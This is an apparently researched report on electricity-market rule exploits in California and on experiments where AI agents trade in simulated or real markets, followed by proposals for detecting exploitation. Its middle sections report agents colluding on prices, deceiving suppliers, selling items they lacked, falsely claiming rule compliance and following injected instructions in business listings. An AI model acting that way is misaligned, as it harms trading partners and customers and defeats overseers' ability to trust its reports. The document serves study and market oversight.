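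Wind and solar farms have a legitimate reason to bid negative prices, because they lose tax credits and similar income when they stop producing. But Hildebrandt values that income at about $30 per MWh, and CAISO doesn't apply its market-power limits to these bids. The bid floor was -$30 per MWh when J.P. Morgan was bidding and is lower now, so an owner who wins the dec game can collect far more per MWh than was possible then.

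### Top-ups for batteries

When batteries joined the market, CAISO generally applied the same top-up rules to them as to gas plants, although batteries don't have most of the start-up and minimum-output costs that justify top-ups.

Suppose a battery's owner sells 100 MWh for the evening, but the battery doesn't have enough charge then. The owner has to buy the energy back at the real-time price, say $200 per MWh. If the owner's real-time bid was $50 per MWh, the top-up formula can count the $150 difference as a loss and pay the owner $15,000. The owner therefore has less reason to forecast the battery's charge accurately, and can increase the payment by bidding lower.

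Batteries received about $18 million in real-time top-ups in 2024, roughly 11 percent of all top-ups, according to Energy-Storage.news' *CAISO monitoring for ‘detrimental market behaviour’ in BESS Bid Cost Recovery process* (2025). CAISO began a reform that year. It reconsidered its first proposal, and its board then unanimously approved a revised one, according to RTO Insider's *CAISO Storage Bid Cost recovery and Default Energy Bids Initiative*.

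Since 1 December 2024, CAISO has limited the bids that batteries can use in the calculation. In the example above, using $120 instead of $50 in the formula would cut the top-up from $15,000 to $8,000, which would still cover much of the loss. The monitor says that losses on buybacks, more than the bids, cause most of these payments.

The monitor wants CAISO to end day-ahead top-ups for batteries and to allow real-time ones only in specific situations. Companies that buy or own batteries have resisted. In comments posted by CAISO (2025), the California Community Choice Association, which represents local public power buyers, opposed a blanket end to day-ahead top-ups. It wanted CAISO to consider who had caused the loss in each case. This would be fairer to an owner whose battery ran short because of CAISO's instructions, but CAISO would have to work out the cause every time.

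CAISO and its monitor also disagree about the order of the work. In June 2026, the monitor objected to a plan to make other battery changes first and then decide whether top-ups still needed reform, according to comments published by CAISO (2026). In July, CAISO's *Straw Proposal on Default Energy Bids, Uplift, and State-of-Charge Management Topic Groups* (2026) again proposed a staged approach. AES, the company whose gas plants J.P. Morgan had rented, supported leaving day-ahead top-ups until later.

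Real-time top-ups to batteries fell to $6.3 million in 2025, or 5 percent of the total, according to CAISO's *Department of Market Monitoring 2025 Special Report on Battery Storage posted*. Battery capacity across CAISO's wider western market grew by 42 percent that year, so the decline wasn't due to fewer batteries. The December 2024 rule probably helped, but changes in market prices may also have contributed.

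### Congestion rights sold too cheaply

Locational pricing leaves CAISO with a surplus whenever lines are full. In the earlier example, buyers in the south pay $50 for power that northern plants sell for $20, and CAISO collects the $30 difference. It uses this money to pay holders of congestion revenue rights, which are contracts tied to the price difference between two points. Whatever is left goes back to the companies that serve customers.

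Those companies receive some of the rights free, based on their past demand. CAISO auctions additional rights to anyone, including traders who own no plants and serve no customers. According to Hildebrandt's 2025 account, the auctioned rights have sold for about 67 cents for every dollar they eventually paid out. CAISO changed the auction in 2019, but electricity customers have still lost about $62 million a year since then.

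Enron had made most of its money on Path 26 in a similar way. Buyers can profit from underpriced rights without submitting a false schedule or breaking any rule. Some discount is reasonable, because the payout is uncertain and buyers can lose money.

A discount of one-third is harder to justify when customers never chose to sell. A power company might accept a poor average return on these rights because they protect it from congestion costs, but Hildebrandt suggested that perhaps 90 percent of the losses in US markets come from financial firms that don't use the rights for this purpose. Hildebrandt's figures for four American markets outside California show losses of between $322 million and $1.06 billion each in 2021.

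## Do AI agents find and exploit market rules?

Humans devised the exploits in the California record. Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents into simulated markets, and a few organisations have let agents trade real goods or money. Many of these agents kept prices above the competitive level or deceived those they dealt with. There is much less evidence on whether an agent would discover an exploit like J.P. Morgan's top-up exploit, because most of the experiments had no payment formula worth exploiting.

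### Exploits, tacit collusion and deception

An agent can exploit a rule without a partner and without making a false statement. J.P. Morgan's bids of -$30 were real offers.

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each has learned that if it undercuts the others, they will cut their prices too. This can happen even when the market's rules are working as intended. Tacit collusion also differs from market power, which lets a seller gain from a high bid even if its rivals never react. A colluding seller could earn more in the short run by undercutting its rivals, but holds back because of how they would respond later.

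Deception means giving a trading partner false information. It can also be an exploit, as when Enron sold reserves that it had no power plant to provide.

The right fix for a market depends on which of these is happening. CAISO removed most of the profit from Strategy A by correcting a formula, but that kind of fix would not lower prices that sellers keep high through tacit collusion. A check for false statements would have missed the -$30 bids.

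### Four power plants on a small grid

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated a grid with seven locations and four power plants, each with its own AI agent. Every location had its own price, as in California since 2009. The plants could produce 157 MW in total, and demand never exceeded 96 MW.

Each agent controlled a single number, the slope of its plant's bids:

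bid = true cost + slope × position in the plant's output range

A plant with a true cost of €20 per MWh and a slope of 60 would offer the first of its 12 blocks of output at €22.50 per MWh and the last at €77.50. The agents used reinforcement learning, trying different slopes and moving towards those that earned more. After each round, an agent saw its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not the other plants' bids. Training lasted 100,000 rounds, and the researchers measured the results over the last 10,000, when the agents had stopped experimenting.

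The researchers ran 18 versions of the market, varying demand, cost differences, and whether the transmission lines had limits. They compared the prices with those that would result if every plant bid its true cost. Prices were only modestly above that level without line limits but much higher with them, especially when demand was high.

Much of this looks like ordinary market power. Without transmission line limits, no single plant is needed to meet demand, because the other three can always supply at least 115 MW. When a line reaches its limit, a plant on the far side may have no competitor.

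Nobody told the agents to collude, and they didn't communicate when bidding. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar result for simple pricing algorithms in 2020. But during training, the software that evaluated the electricity agents' bids could use joint information about the market, which competing companies would not normally share. This may have made coordination easier to learn.

### Collusion, market power or poor learning?

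Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked three suspicious cases out of the 18 for closer study. They wanted cases in which prices were fairly stable and at least one plant could have earned more, for a while, by bidding differently. They then ran three tests:

- They forced one agent to make whatever bid would earn the most in the current round. If the others were colluding, they should lower their bids for a while as punishment and then go back to their old ones.
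- They retrained all the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profits. Tacit collusion depends on both, so bids should fall.
- Starting from the bids the agents had learned, they let each plant in turn switch to its most profitable bid. If the agents had been colluding, the first plants to switch should gain, but profits should later fall below where they started.

In the two low-demand cases, the other plants punished the forced deviation and then stopped. In one of these cases, a plant barely took part, perhaps because the other two could punish the deviation without it. The third test also came out as expected in both cases. In the remaining case, with medium demand, the researchers found none of these signs and attributed the high prices to market power.

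The memory test gave a weaker result than the researchers' summary suggests. Bids did not fall consistently when the agents lost their memory. The researchers still counted the test as evidence of collusion in the two low-demand cases, because the agents stopped punishing their rivals. That is weak evidence, since an agent with almost no memory can hardly punish a rival for something it has forgotten.

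High prices can also come from poor learning, if an agent never finds a better bid available to it. The punishment test helps rule this out, since a badly trained agent has no obvious reason to cut its bids and later restore them. The test isn't conclusive, because the forced deviation may have produced prices the agents had rarely seen, and they could have reacted oddly.

A more direct check is to freeze every agent but one and retrain that one from scratch. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) reports this check in a simulated electricity market with ten generators. Six of the ten gained nothing. The average gain was about 0.2 percent and the largest was 1.27 percent, so these agents had already learned nearly everything they could.

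Using both kinds of check on the same market would separate the explanations fairly well, provided the frozen rivals can still react to what the retrained agent does:

| Explanation for high prices | Would one different bid pay off immediately? | Would retraining one agent raise its long-run profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | No | No |
| Tacit collusion | Yes | No, because rivals retaliate |
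| Poor learning | Yes | Yes |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran the immediate check but not the retraining check. Tacit collusion is probably the best explanation for their two low-demand cases, although they describe their results as an alarm bell rather than conclusive.

The agents in this simulation could not exploit a rule the way traders did in California, because the simulated market had one price per location and a single round of bidding for each period, with no make-whole payments, reserves or congestion payments. Adding CAISO's original make-whole payment formula to a simulation like this would show whether a learning agent can find Strategy A.

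### Language models selling solar power

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates a neighbourhood in which ten households with solar panels sell power to ten without. Sellers can always sell to the utility for 10 cents per kWh, and buyers can always buy from it for 20 cents, so both gain if they trade with each other at any price in between.

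In each round, an auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. It sets one price for everybody, halfway between the last bid and asking price it matched. With supply and demand in balance, the equilibrium price is 15 cents, and each side gains 5 cents per kWh.

OpenAI's gpt-5-mini made the decisions for all 20 households. For each household, the model received the household's role, the two utility prices and the results of the last ten rounds, with instructions to choose a bid that would earn the most over future rounds. The price rose from about 14 cents to 18 over 100 rounds and was still rising at the end. At 18 cents, sellers gain 8 cents per kWh and buyers gain 2.

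The researchers explain that sellers kept asking for more because buyers would accept almost anything below the utility's 20 cents. This can't be the whole explanation. Sellers should likewise have accepted almost anything above 10 cents, so buyers could have pushed the price down just as easily. Perhaps the model bargains harder when its prompt calls it a seller. A much simpler method, which mostly repeats whichever price has paid best so far, also settled above the equilibrium, at about 16.5 cents.

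Lotfi and colleagues did not test for collusion, for example by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how the others responded. A price away from equilibrium could also result from poor trading by the agents. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) covers experiments with auctions of this general type, in which both buyers and sellers name prices. Markets of language models stayed further from the competitive equilibrium than markets of people did, and the paper treats collusion as only one possible reason for a failure to reach equilibrium.

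The solar study also raised both utility prices by 7 cents without training the agents further, and the result may matter more for market operators. The simple learners kept bidding at the old prices and did worse than agents that bid at random. The language models adjusted at once because their prompt contained the new prices.

An agent that can read a new rule might therefore adapt to it much faster than J.P. Morgan's traders did. Still, two changed numbers in a short prompt are much easier to handle than an amended tariff.

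### When the first offer wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University had AI agents shop for customers who wanted restaurant meals or building work, while other agents represented the businesses. The larger version of the experiment had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's result was the value of the order minus its price, and an order that missed any requirement was worth nothing. For example, a customer who valued a meal at $40 and paid $18 gained $22 if the meal met every requirement, but lost $18 if the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating they had asked for.

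The shopping agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later offers. In the mildest case, however, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the advantage was 4.5-fold, with 60 percent of orders going to the first offer and 13.3 percent to the third.

A business in this market could therefore gain more by answering faster than by cutting its price. None of the simulated businesses did so, because the agents did not learn from one transaction to the next. The experiment revealed a weakness that agents could exploit, but it did not test whether they would find it.

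Raising the number of search results from three to 100 also reduced total customer benefit, by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Even with 100 results, most models contacted only a few businesses.

In a separate test, the researchers themselves wrote deceptive business descriptions that claimed fake awards, warned of food poisoning at competitors, or contained text disguised as instructions to the shopping agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and the fake instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

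### Selling the same item twice

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, built a second-hand market where agents both buy and sell, and the consequences of one deal carry over into the next. They first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents using one model. They then copied each market, switched 20 agents to the model being tested, and ran the copy for another week. They tested five models under three sets of instructions in each market, for a total of 45 runs.

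The platform doesn't set an item aside when a seller accepts an offer, so the seller can accept another offer for the same item. It counts a sale as complete once both sides confirm it, whether or not the item exists. Enron's paper trading relied on a similar gap in market rules.

Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise one item to several buyers. They made 71 such attempts in total, and 58 ended in a completed sale. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, the attempts rose to 107. Some of that increase came from more trading. The number of deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, so attempts per 100 deals rose only from 4.9 to 5.6.

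At least some of this was probably carelessness. In the original market run by GPT-5.5, agents tried to promise each of 150 items more than once, but they considered doing so in their recorded reasoning for only 84. For at least 66 items, there is no sign that the agent had noticed the conflict.

The researchers also told the 20 agents to get money out of other traders by such means as listing items they didn't own. This table gives the share of their sales that the platform counted as complete although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had claimed:

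| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from items the sellers had never held. The researchers then recalculated the results, assuming that any inspection before the buyer's confirmation would reveal the problem and that the buyer would back out. Earnings were then almost the same under both sets of instructions, at $17.65 and $18.18, so the extra profit came almost entirely from the platform's loose definition of a completed sale.

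This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a California exploit, but the researchers had told the agents to sell things they didn't own, so the agents didn't discover the strategy themselves. The agents also made double promises under ordinary instructions, without being told to, though many of these may have been mistakes.

### Simulated vending businesses

*Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it only on its final bank balance. In the "arena" version, several models compete at the same location.

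This scoring rule has an obvious flaw, because a model can raise its score in ways that no real business owner should want. In September 2026, Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of them colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not telling suppliers when they had sent the same order twice.

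It isn't clear that dishonesty increased earnings. GPT-6 Sol earned the most of the three, with an average of $14,428 over six solo runs. Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, which was less than the older Opus 5. The arena comparison is even less certain because the three models met in only four games.

Earlier models did collude, and openly. In a game that summer, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could e-mail each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

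This was explicit collusion, because the models made an agreement. Among human competitors it would be an illegal cartel. GPT-5.6 Sol then deceived its partners by undercutting the agreed price by one cent a bottle. Neither the agreement nor the deception exploited a market rule. An operator who looked only at prices would have seen two sellers at $2.15 and one at $2.14, and could have mistaken this for tacit collusion or even competition.

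### Agents trading with real money

Agents have also traded outside simulations. In Project Deal, an office market that Anthropic ran for its staff, Claude agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, according to ForkLog. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and staff exchanged goods based on only one of them. No person approved the deals. But the agents had little to exploit, because the sellers were colleagues who had to hand over the items afterwards, and people were paid only for sales.

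*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two trading systems in which much more money was at stake. In the first, users funded 3,505 agents with real cryptocurrency. For 21 days the agents traded 12 "memecoins", joke currencies that people buy mainly to speculate. Only 16.2 percent of the accounts finished with a profit.

In the second system, which ran from June 2026, most agents traded at live prices in practice accounts. These accounts were more forgiving than the real exchange because they charged no financing costs, filled every order at the current price, and closed losing positions about twice as late. An agent looking for flaws could have exploited these differences. The agents still lost $217,000 in about seven weeks, most of it pretend money. In one August week, 15 percent of them were ahead, compared with 53 percent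 of a sample of human traders.

None of the paper's four main findings is about an agent exploiting a market's rules. This is only weak evidence that live agents don't exploit them. The researchers, whose laboratory built both systems, were studying risk and profit, not searching for unusual payments. The agents were also poor traders and less capable than the best models of late 2026.

The trading record shows how easily agents can act alike without coordinating. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in the first system bought the same coin within one hour. They all ran on the same model and saw similar information. In an electricity market, a monitor might mistake similar behavior in bidding for collusion.

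Like the shopping agents that took the first offer, agents in the second system strongly favoured what the system showed them. They saw a list of the three assets that had risen the most. They picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although the two had performed about equally well.

### Do instructions or training reduce this behaviour?

Specific instructions may make the behaviours they prohibit rarer. The ordinary prompt in Wang and colleagues' second-hand market told agents to list only items they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private, but it did not specifically forbid promising one item to several buyers. The tested agents made 71 double promises, compared with 34 attempts to list items they didn't own and nine overstatements of an item's condition. The researchers didn't vary the prompt to test whether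 the instructions caused this difference.

The privacy instruction was much less effective. The same agents tried about 1,000 times to share personal details, send photos without privacy protection, or move a conversation or payment off the platform.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini hardly changed their behaviour when the researchers told them to cheat, while GPT-5.4 changed its behaviour a lot. Training may explain why GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4-mini tried to list items it didn't own 22 times under both sets of instructions, so a model that ignores an order to cheat isn't necessarily honest.

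Andon Labs' results suggest that improvements in one model may not carry over to the next. The company had caught Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview deceiving others to increase their balances. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model, Opus 4.8, showed no deception and formed fewer price cartels, although it also earned less. A later model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a competing offer and was the only model in its arena games to propose fixing prices. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

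Limits built into the trading system worked better than requests in the prompt. To make agents more careful, Barton and colleagues asked them to state before each trade how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position. The agents complied less than half the time, and took the same risks when they did. Of the trades with such a statement, 5.8 percent ended in a forced closure, compared with 1.2 percent of the others. Users had much more influence through a risk setting, which largely determined how much an agent borrowed.

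## How could an operator detect AI agents exploiting its rules?

J.P. Morgan's bids stood out because its plants lost money in the market but received several times those losses in payments from the operator. The same pattern could reveal an AI agent exploiting the rules. An operator can look for it without knowing which rule the agent is exploiting or whether anyone intended the exploitation.

### A search in five steps

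In a hypothetical marketplace, AI agents buy and sell translation work. When a buyer cancels an order, the operator pays the seller $3 for the time it had set aside, and recovers the money through a fee on all users. One owner runs both a buyer agent and a seller agent. The buyer repeatedly places and cancels orders with the seller, which collects $3 each time.

The operator starts by listing every payment in its rules that an agent can receive without verified delivery. Here that means the cancellation payment. Other markets might have sign-up credits, referral bonuses or fees for standing by, and California had congestion payments and top-ups. The operator can make this list before the first agent trades, but it should be strict about what counts as verified. In Wang and colleagues' simulated second-hand market, a sale was complete once buyer and seller confirmed it, but their confirmation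 doesn't verify delivery when one owner controls both.

The second step is to calculate each agent's profit with and without the listed payments. Say the seller agent earns $400 a month from finished translations, spends $380, and collects $900 for 300 cancelled orders. Its profit is $920 with the cancellation payments and $20 without them. The operator knows what it paid each agent but may have to guess the agent's costs, which could be a few cents of computing or a human translator's wages. If the guess is too uncertain, the operator can use a cruder measure, the share of the agent's income that comes from the listed payments.

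Third, the operator searches for loops and cancelled commitments. It looks for money that leaves an account, passes through others and returns, and investigates if it paid somebody along the way. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which proposes supervised markets of AI agents, includes a search for circular transactions. For cancellations, the operator tracks how often each agent cancels and how much it earns by doing so. An agent that constantly cancels without earning anything from it may be badly built, but it isn't exploiting a payment.

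The fourth step is to group accounts by owner and repeat the earlier steps for each group. CAISO's search for Death Star loops missed any loop that used two scheduling identities. CAISO thought a loop through its own grid under a second identity would usually be profitable only if that identity held an older contract exempt from congestion fees. An agent market may have no comparable obstacle to using several identities. If the owner in the example spreads the 300 cancellations over 60 seller agents, each agent collects $15 a month and none stands out.

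The operator investigates only after that, by questioning the owner and asking for records. It can't skip this step, because unusual results may have an innocent cause. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a 2026 study of language-model agents in a simulated market, similarly found outcome-based evidence about collusion "insufficient in either direction", so normal-looking results don't clear an agent either.

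### How many flags would be right?

Suppose the marketplace has 10,000 selling agents and 50 of them use the exploit. A screen catches 90 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. These numbers are invented, but a screen this accurate would be a good one. It flags 45 exploiting agents and 199 honest ones, so only about 18 percent of its flags are correct.

The general formula is

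share of flags that are right = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of agents using the exploit, c is the share of those that the screen catches, and f is the share of honest agents it wrongly flags. When p is small, the honest agents' mistakes swamp everything else. Here p is 0.5 percent. Raising c from 90 to 100 percent would add five correct flags, while halving f would remove about 100 wrong ones.

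A second test can separate most of the exploiting agents from the honest ones. Suppose the first screen looks for frequent cancellations, and the operator then runs the profit test on the 244 flagged agents. Assume the test confirms 80 percent of the exploiting agents and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Exploiting agents | Honest agents | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
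| After the first screen | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| After the profit test, if it wrongly confirms 5% | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| After the profit test, if it wrongly confirms 30% | 36 | 60 | 38% |

The last row may be closer to what an operator would see. An honest seller whose customers cancel a lot will fail the first screen and also receive many cancellation payments, so the two tests tend to wrongly flag the same sellers. A second test helps most when it uses different information, such as whether the buyer and seller share an owner. Adding the second test also raises the number of exploiting agents the operator misses from five to 14 out of 50.

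False alarms can fall unevenly on honest traders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned detector in a simulated financial market. The detector caught every episode of the conduct it was designed to find, but it also flagged 15 percent of a large, legitimate trader's sessions. If those errors were independent, the trader would have an 80 percent chance of being flagged at least once in ten sessions. An operator that automatically suspended flagged agents would repeatedly shut out one of its most useful participants.

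### What CAISO knew that an agent market may not

CAISO dealt with registered companies, and it metered what their plants produced. An open agent market might have neither advantage.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where anyone can register an agent's identity and other accounts can rate the agent. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. The data cover three blockchains, from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

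| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings with no evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.3 cents |

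Most of these identities don't belong to a working agent, and their ratings are weak evidence of whether anybody received a service. The number of identities has kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 in blockchain-based AI markets by October.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing who had first put money into their accounts. This is a reasonable way to group accounts whose owners are unknown, but it produces leads rather than proof of common ownership, because a platform can fund or register accounts for many separate customers. One account associated with the Nookplot platform registered 6,975 agent identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Grouping those identities by registrant would have treated thousands of possible owners as one.

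Checking the quality of work is harder than checking identity. A meter can confirm that a plant delivered 100 MWh, but confirming that a translation arrived on time doesn't show that it is useful. Proof of payment shows only that money moved, not what the buyer got for it. The operator can pay a person or another AI system to check a sample of the work, but those checks will have an error rate, as the operator's screens do.

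The third difference is that thousands of agents may be copies of one model. California's exploits took months or years to spread from firm to firm, but copies with similar instructions could all find the same exploit on the same day without communicating. Similarly, many of the memecoin-trading agents bought the same coin within an hour.

Any screen that compares an agent with its peers would fail if most sellers were collecting cancellation payments for fake orders, because a seller that did so would look normal. But the flags from a screen with fixed limits would become more reliable. If 2,000 of the 10,000 agents in the example used the exploit, the screen would flag 1,800 of them and 160 honest agents, so 92 percent of its flags would be right. The market might be losing a lot of money by then, so an operator should also set an alarm on the total it pays out under each rule. That alarm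 would go off even if every agent were using the same exploit.

An agent market could be easier to monitor than California's electricity market in one respect. CAISO couldn't see the private deals between Enron and its partners. In *Magentic Marketplace*, agents register, search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay through a central server, so its operator could record negotiations as well as sales. The operator couldn't record conversations that agents continued outside the server.

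### Tracing an agent to its owner

The fourth step of the search depends on knowing who owns what. *Distributional AGI Safety* makes the most direct proposal, which is to require each agent to have an unforgeable digital identity tied to a verified legal owner before it may trade. Agents created by other agents would inherit the link. Kevin Werbach has proposed tiered registration, modelled on company law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier, and the standard tier also records what it does, who is responsible for it and what data it may use. In return, the deployer gets legal protections, which is sensible because the owners with the most to hide would otherwise have the least reason to register.

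According to PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent*, a note from the International Monetary Fund gives financial regulators similar advice. It calls for financial bots to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities, and argues that fraud models trained on human behaviour become ineffective when agents make the payments.

Many tools for identifying AI agents and logging their actions have been proposed, but far fewer exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether agent identities and auditable logs would work at scale. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking the public basic questions, such as how agents differ from other software, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026), a technical design for a federation of identity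 registries, was an experimental draft as of late October.

According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, the cryptographic standards are mature, but no widely trusted body issues agents' credentials in open markets. Credentials are also hard to cancel once issued, because nobody keeps in touch with everyone who might check them. The report's example of the result is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person.

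Closed networks are further ahead in recognising agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which opened in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, its bank and the buyer's bank recognise that an agent made the purchase. An operator that controls entry can do something similar today by checking each agent owner's identity at registration and tying payouts to a verified bank account. It would still have to watch for owners who use other people's names.

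*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an unregistered agent after it has acted. The affected party sees what the agent did, and the company that hosts its language model has logs linked to a customer account, but neither can match the actions to the account alone. An authorised investigator places a distinctive mark in something the agent will read, such as an unusual reference code in a support message, then asks the company to search a short period of its logs for that mark.

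Exact codes worked almost perfectly when the agent's software passed them on unchanged. Marks made from a combination of topics or styles can survive summarising, but they are less precise. With one setting, the method found 96.9 percent of marked web pages and wrongly matched 10.6 percent of unmarked ones. If 1,000 other sessions were active, that error rate would produce about 106 false matches, so the method can only give the model company a list of sessions to review. It doesn't work if the agent's owner runs the language model on the owner's own computers, because no outside company has logs to search.

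Some researchers try to make fake identities useless instead of finding out who is behind them. In *Anduin* (2026), an agent's reputation comes from completed payments, starting with those of the buyer's own trading partners. Zhang and colleagues limit how much money can flow towards untrusted accounts. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a dishonest group, the group can put at most $20 at risk, however many identities it has. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

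However, approving a common payment this way costs 4 to 21 cents. On Base, where Xiong and colleagues could match payments to agents, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. The protection would be affordable for larger purchases but not for the tiny ones many of these agents make.

A good reputation score also helps only if agents use it. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), twelve simulated sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and one dishonest owner controlled some of the sellers. The dishonest sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, while honest sellers' stayed near perfect. The buyers, which ran on leading models, didn't consistently act on this difference. When the dishonest owner controlled nine of the twelve sellers, those nine took 10 to 17 percent of the revenue. The buyers were clearly avoiding most of the bad offers, but the operator could have screened out more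 of them just by reading the scores.

### What the logs should contain

A marketplace's own log can cover bids, messages, cancellations and payments, but the operator needs records from the agents' owners for anything that happens outside the marketplace. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation cryptographically sign the record of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared log that reveals any later change. This prevents an owner from secretly rewriting the record after an investigation begins. The record could still have been false when it was signed, so the operator should compare the two sides' records of each deal.

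Shared logs matter most for detecting collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the records that trading agents keep, notes that no single firm's records can show whether agents are colluding or failing together. Each firm sees its own agent set a price but cannot see how the others respond.

In the J.P. Morgan case, the company's own profit figures showed where the money came from. This suggests also keeping the owner's instructions to the agent, including every later change, and the profit reports the owner received. An operator could require owners to save these records with dates and hand them over on request. Owners will reasonably object to giving a marketplace their business strategy, so it would be better for the operator to request the records only after flagging suspicious activity.

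### AI systems as monitors

Ten thousand agents can produce far more messages than a human team could read, so another AI system is a natural choice to monitor them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes "overseer" agents as a counterpart to market surveillance teams. Overseers would watch agents' behaviour, such as prices and bids, and their communication, such as messages and what they store in memory. They could slow an agent down or call in a person.

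Early tests favour simpler tools over language models for at least part of the detection work. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 900 artificial trading records and asked which ones belonged to a manipulation scheme. A conventional detector, trained on labelled examples and given the same evidence, did better than all four. The models also relied on account names that hinted at a trader's role, which real manipulators don't choose. When the researchers replaced these with neutral names, the models' scores fell by 8 to 18 points on a 100-point scale that combines how many schemes a monitor catches with how many of its flags are right.

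Conventional detectors have done well on real electricity cartels too. In *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, Proz and Huber (2025) studied two Italian cases and correctly classified up to about 95 percent of tenders as collusive or competitive when the cartel included all suppliers. But they had known cartels to train on, and a new exploit would have no labelled examples. At a 5 percent error rate, an operator screening 10,000 agents would also misclassify about 500 of them, and nearly all of those would be false alarms if exploits were rare.

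The profit calculation needs only payment records and an estimate of costs, not training examples or a language model. An operator should probably run it first, then use AI monitors to read the messages of the agents it flags. Staff would then have a shorter list of agents to review, with some of the evidence attached.

### Can an agent's reasoning show its purpose?

In the Terra-Gen battery case, emails gave FERC direct evidence of intent. Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, which could provide similar evidence. If the buyer agent in the translation market had written that it would cancel the order so that the seller could collect $3, an investigator would need little other evidence.

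What an agent writes is useful when it shows that the agent had the relevant facts. Luo and colleagues describe a trading agent, running on an older DeepSeek model, that operated under a rule against trades more than 10 percent away from the previous day's price. The agent wrote that the price had risen 15.4 percent, "far exceeding" the limit, but it tried to sell anyway and stated that the order complied with all the rules. The first statement is good evidence that the agent had registered the problem, but its claim of compliance has no value as evidence.

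An investigator should give more weight to reasoning that describes an exploit than to reasoning that denies one. AI monitors may not do this without help. When Luo and colleagues showed a monitor the trader's explanation along with the order, one model, Claude Fable, became more likely to accept orders that broke the rules. Explicitly telling it to check the order against the rules reduced this error.

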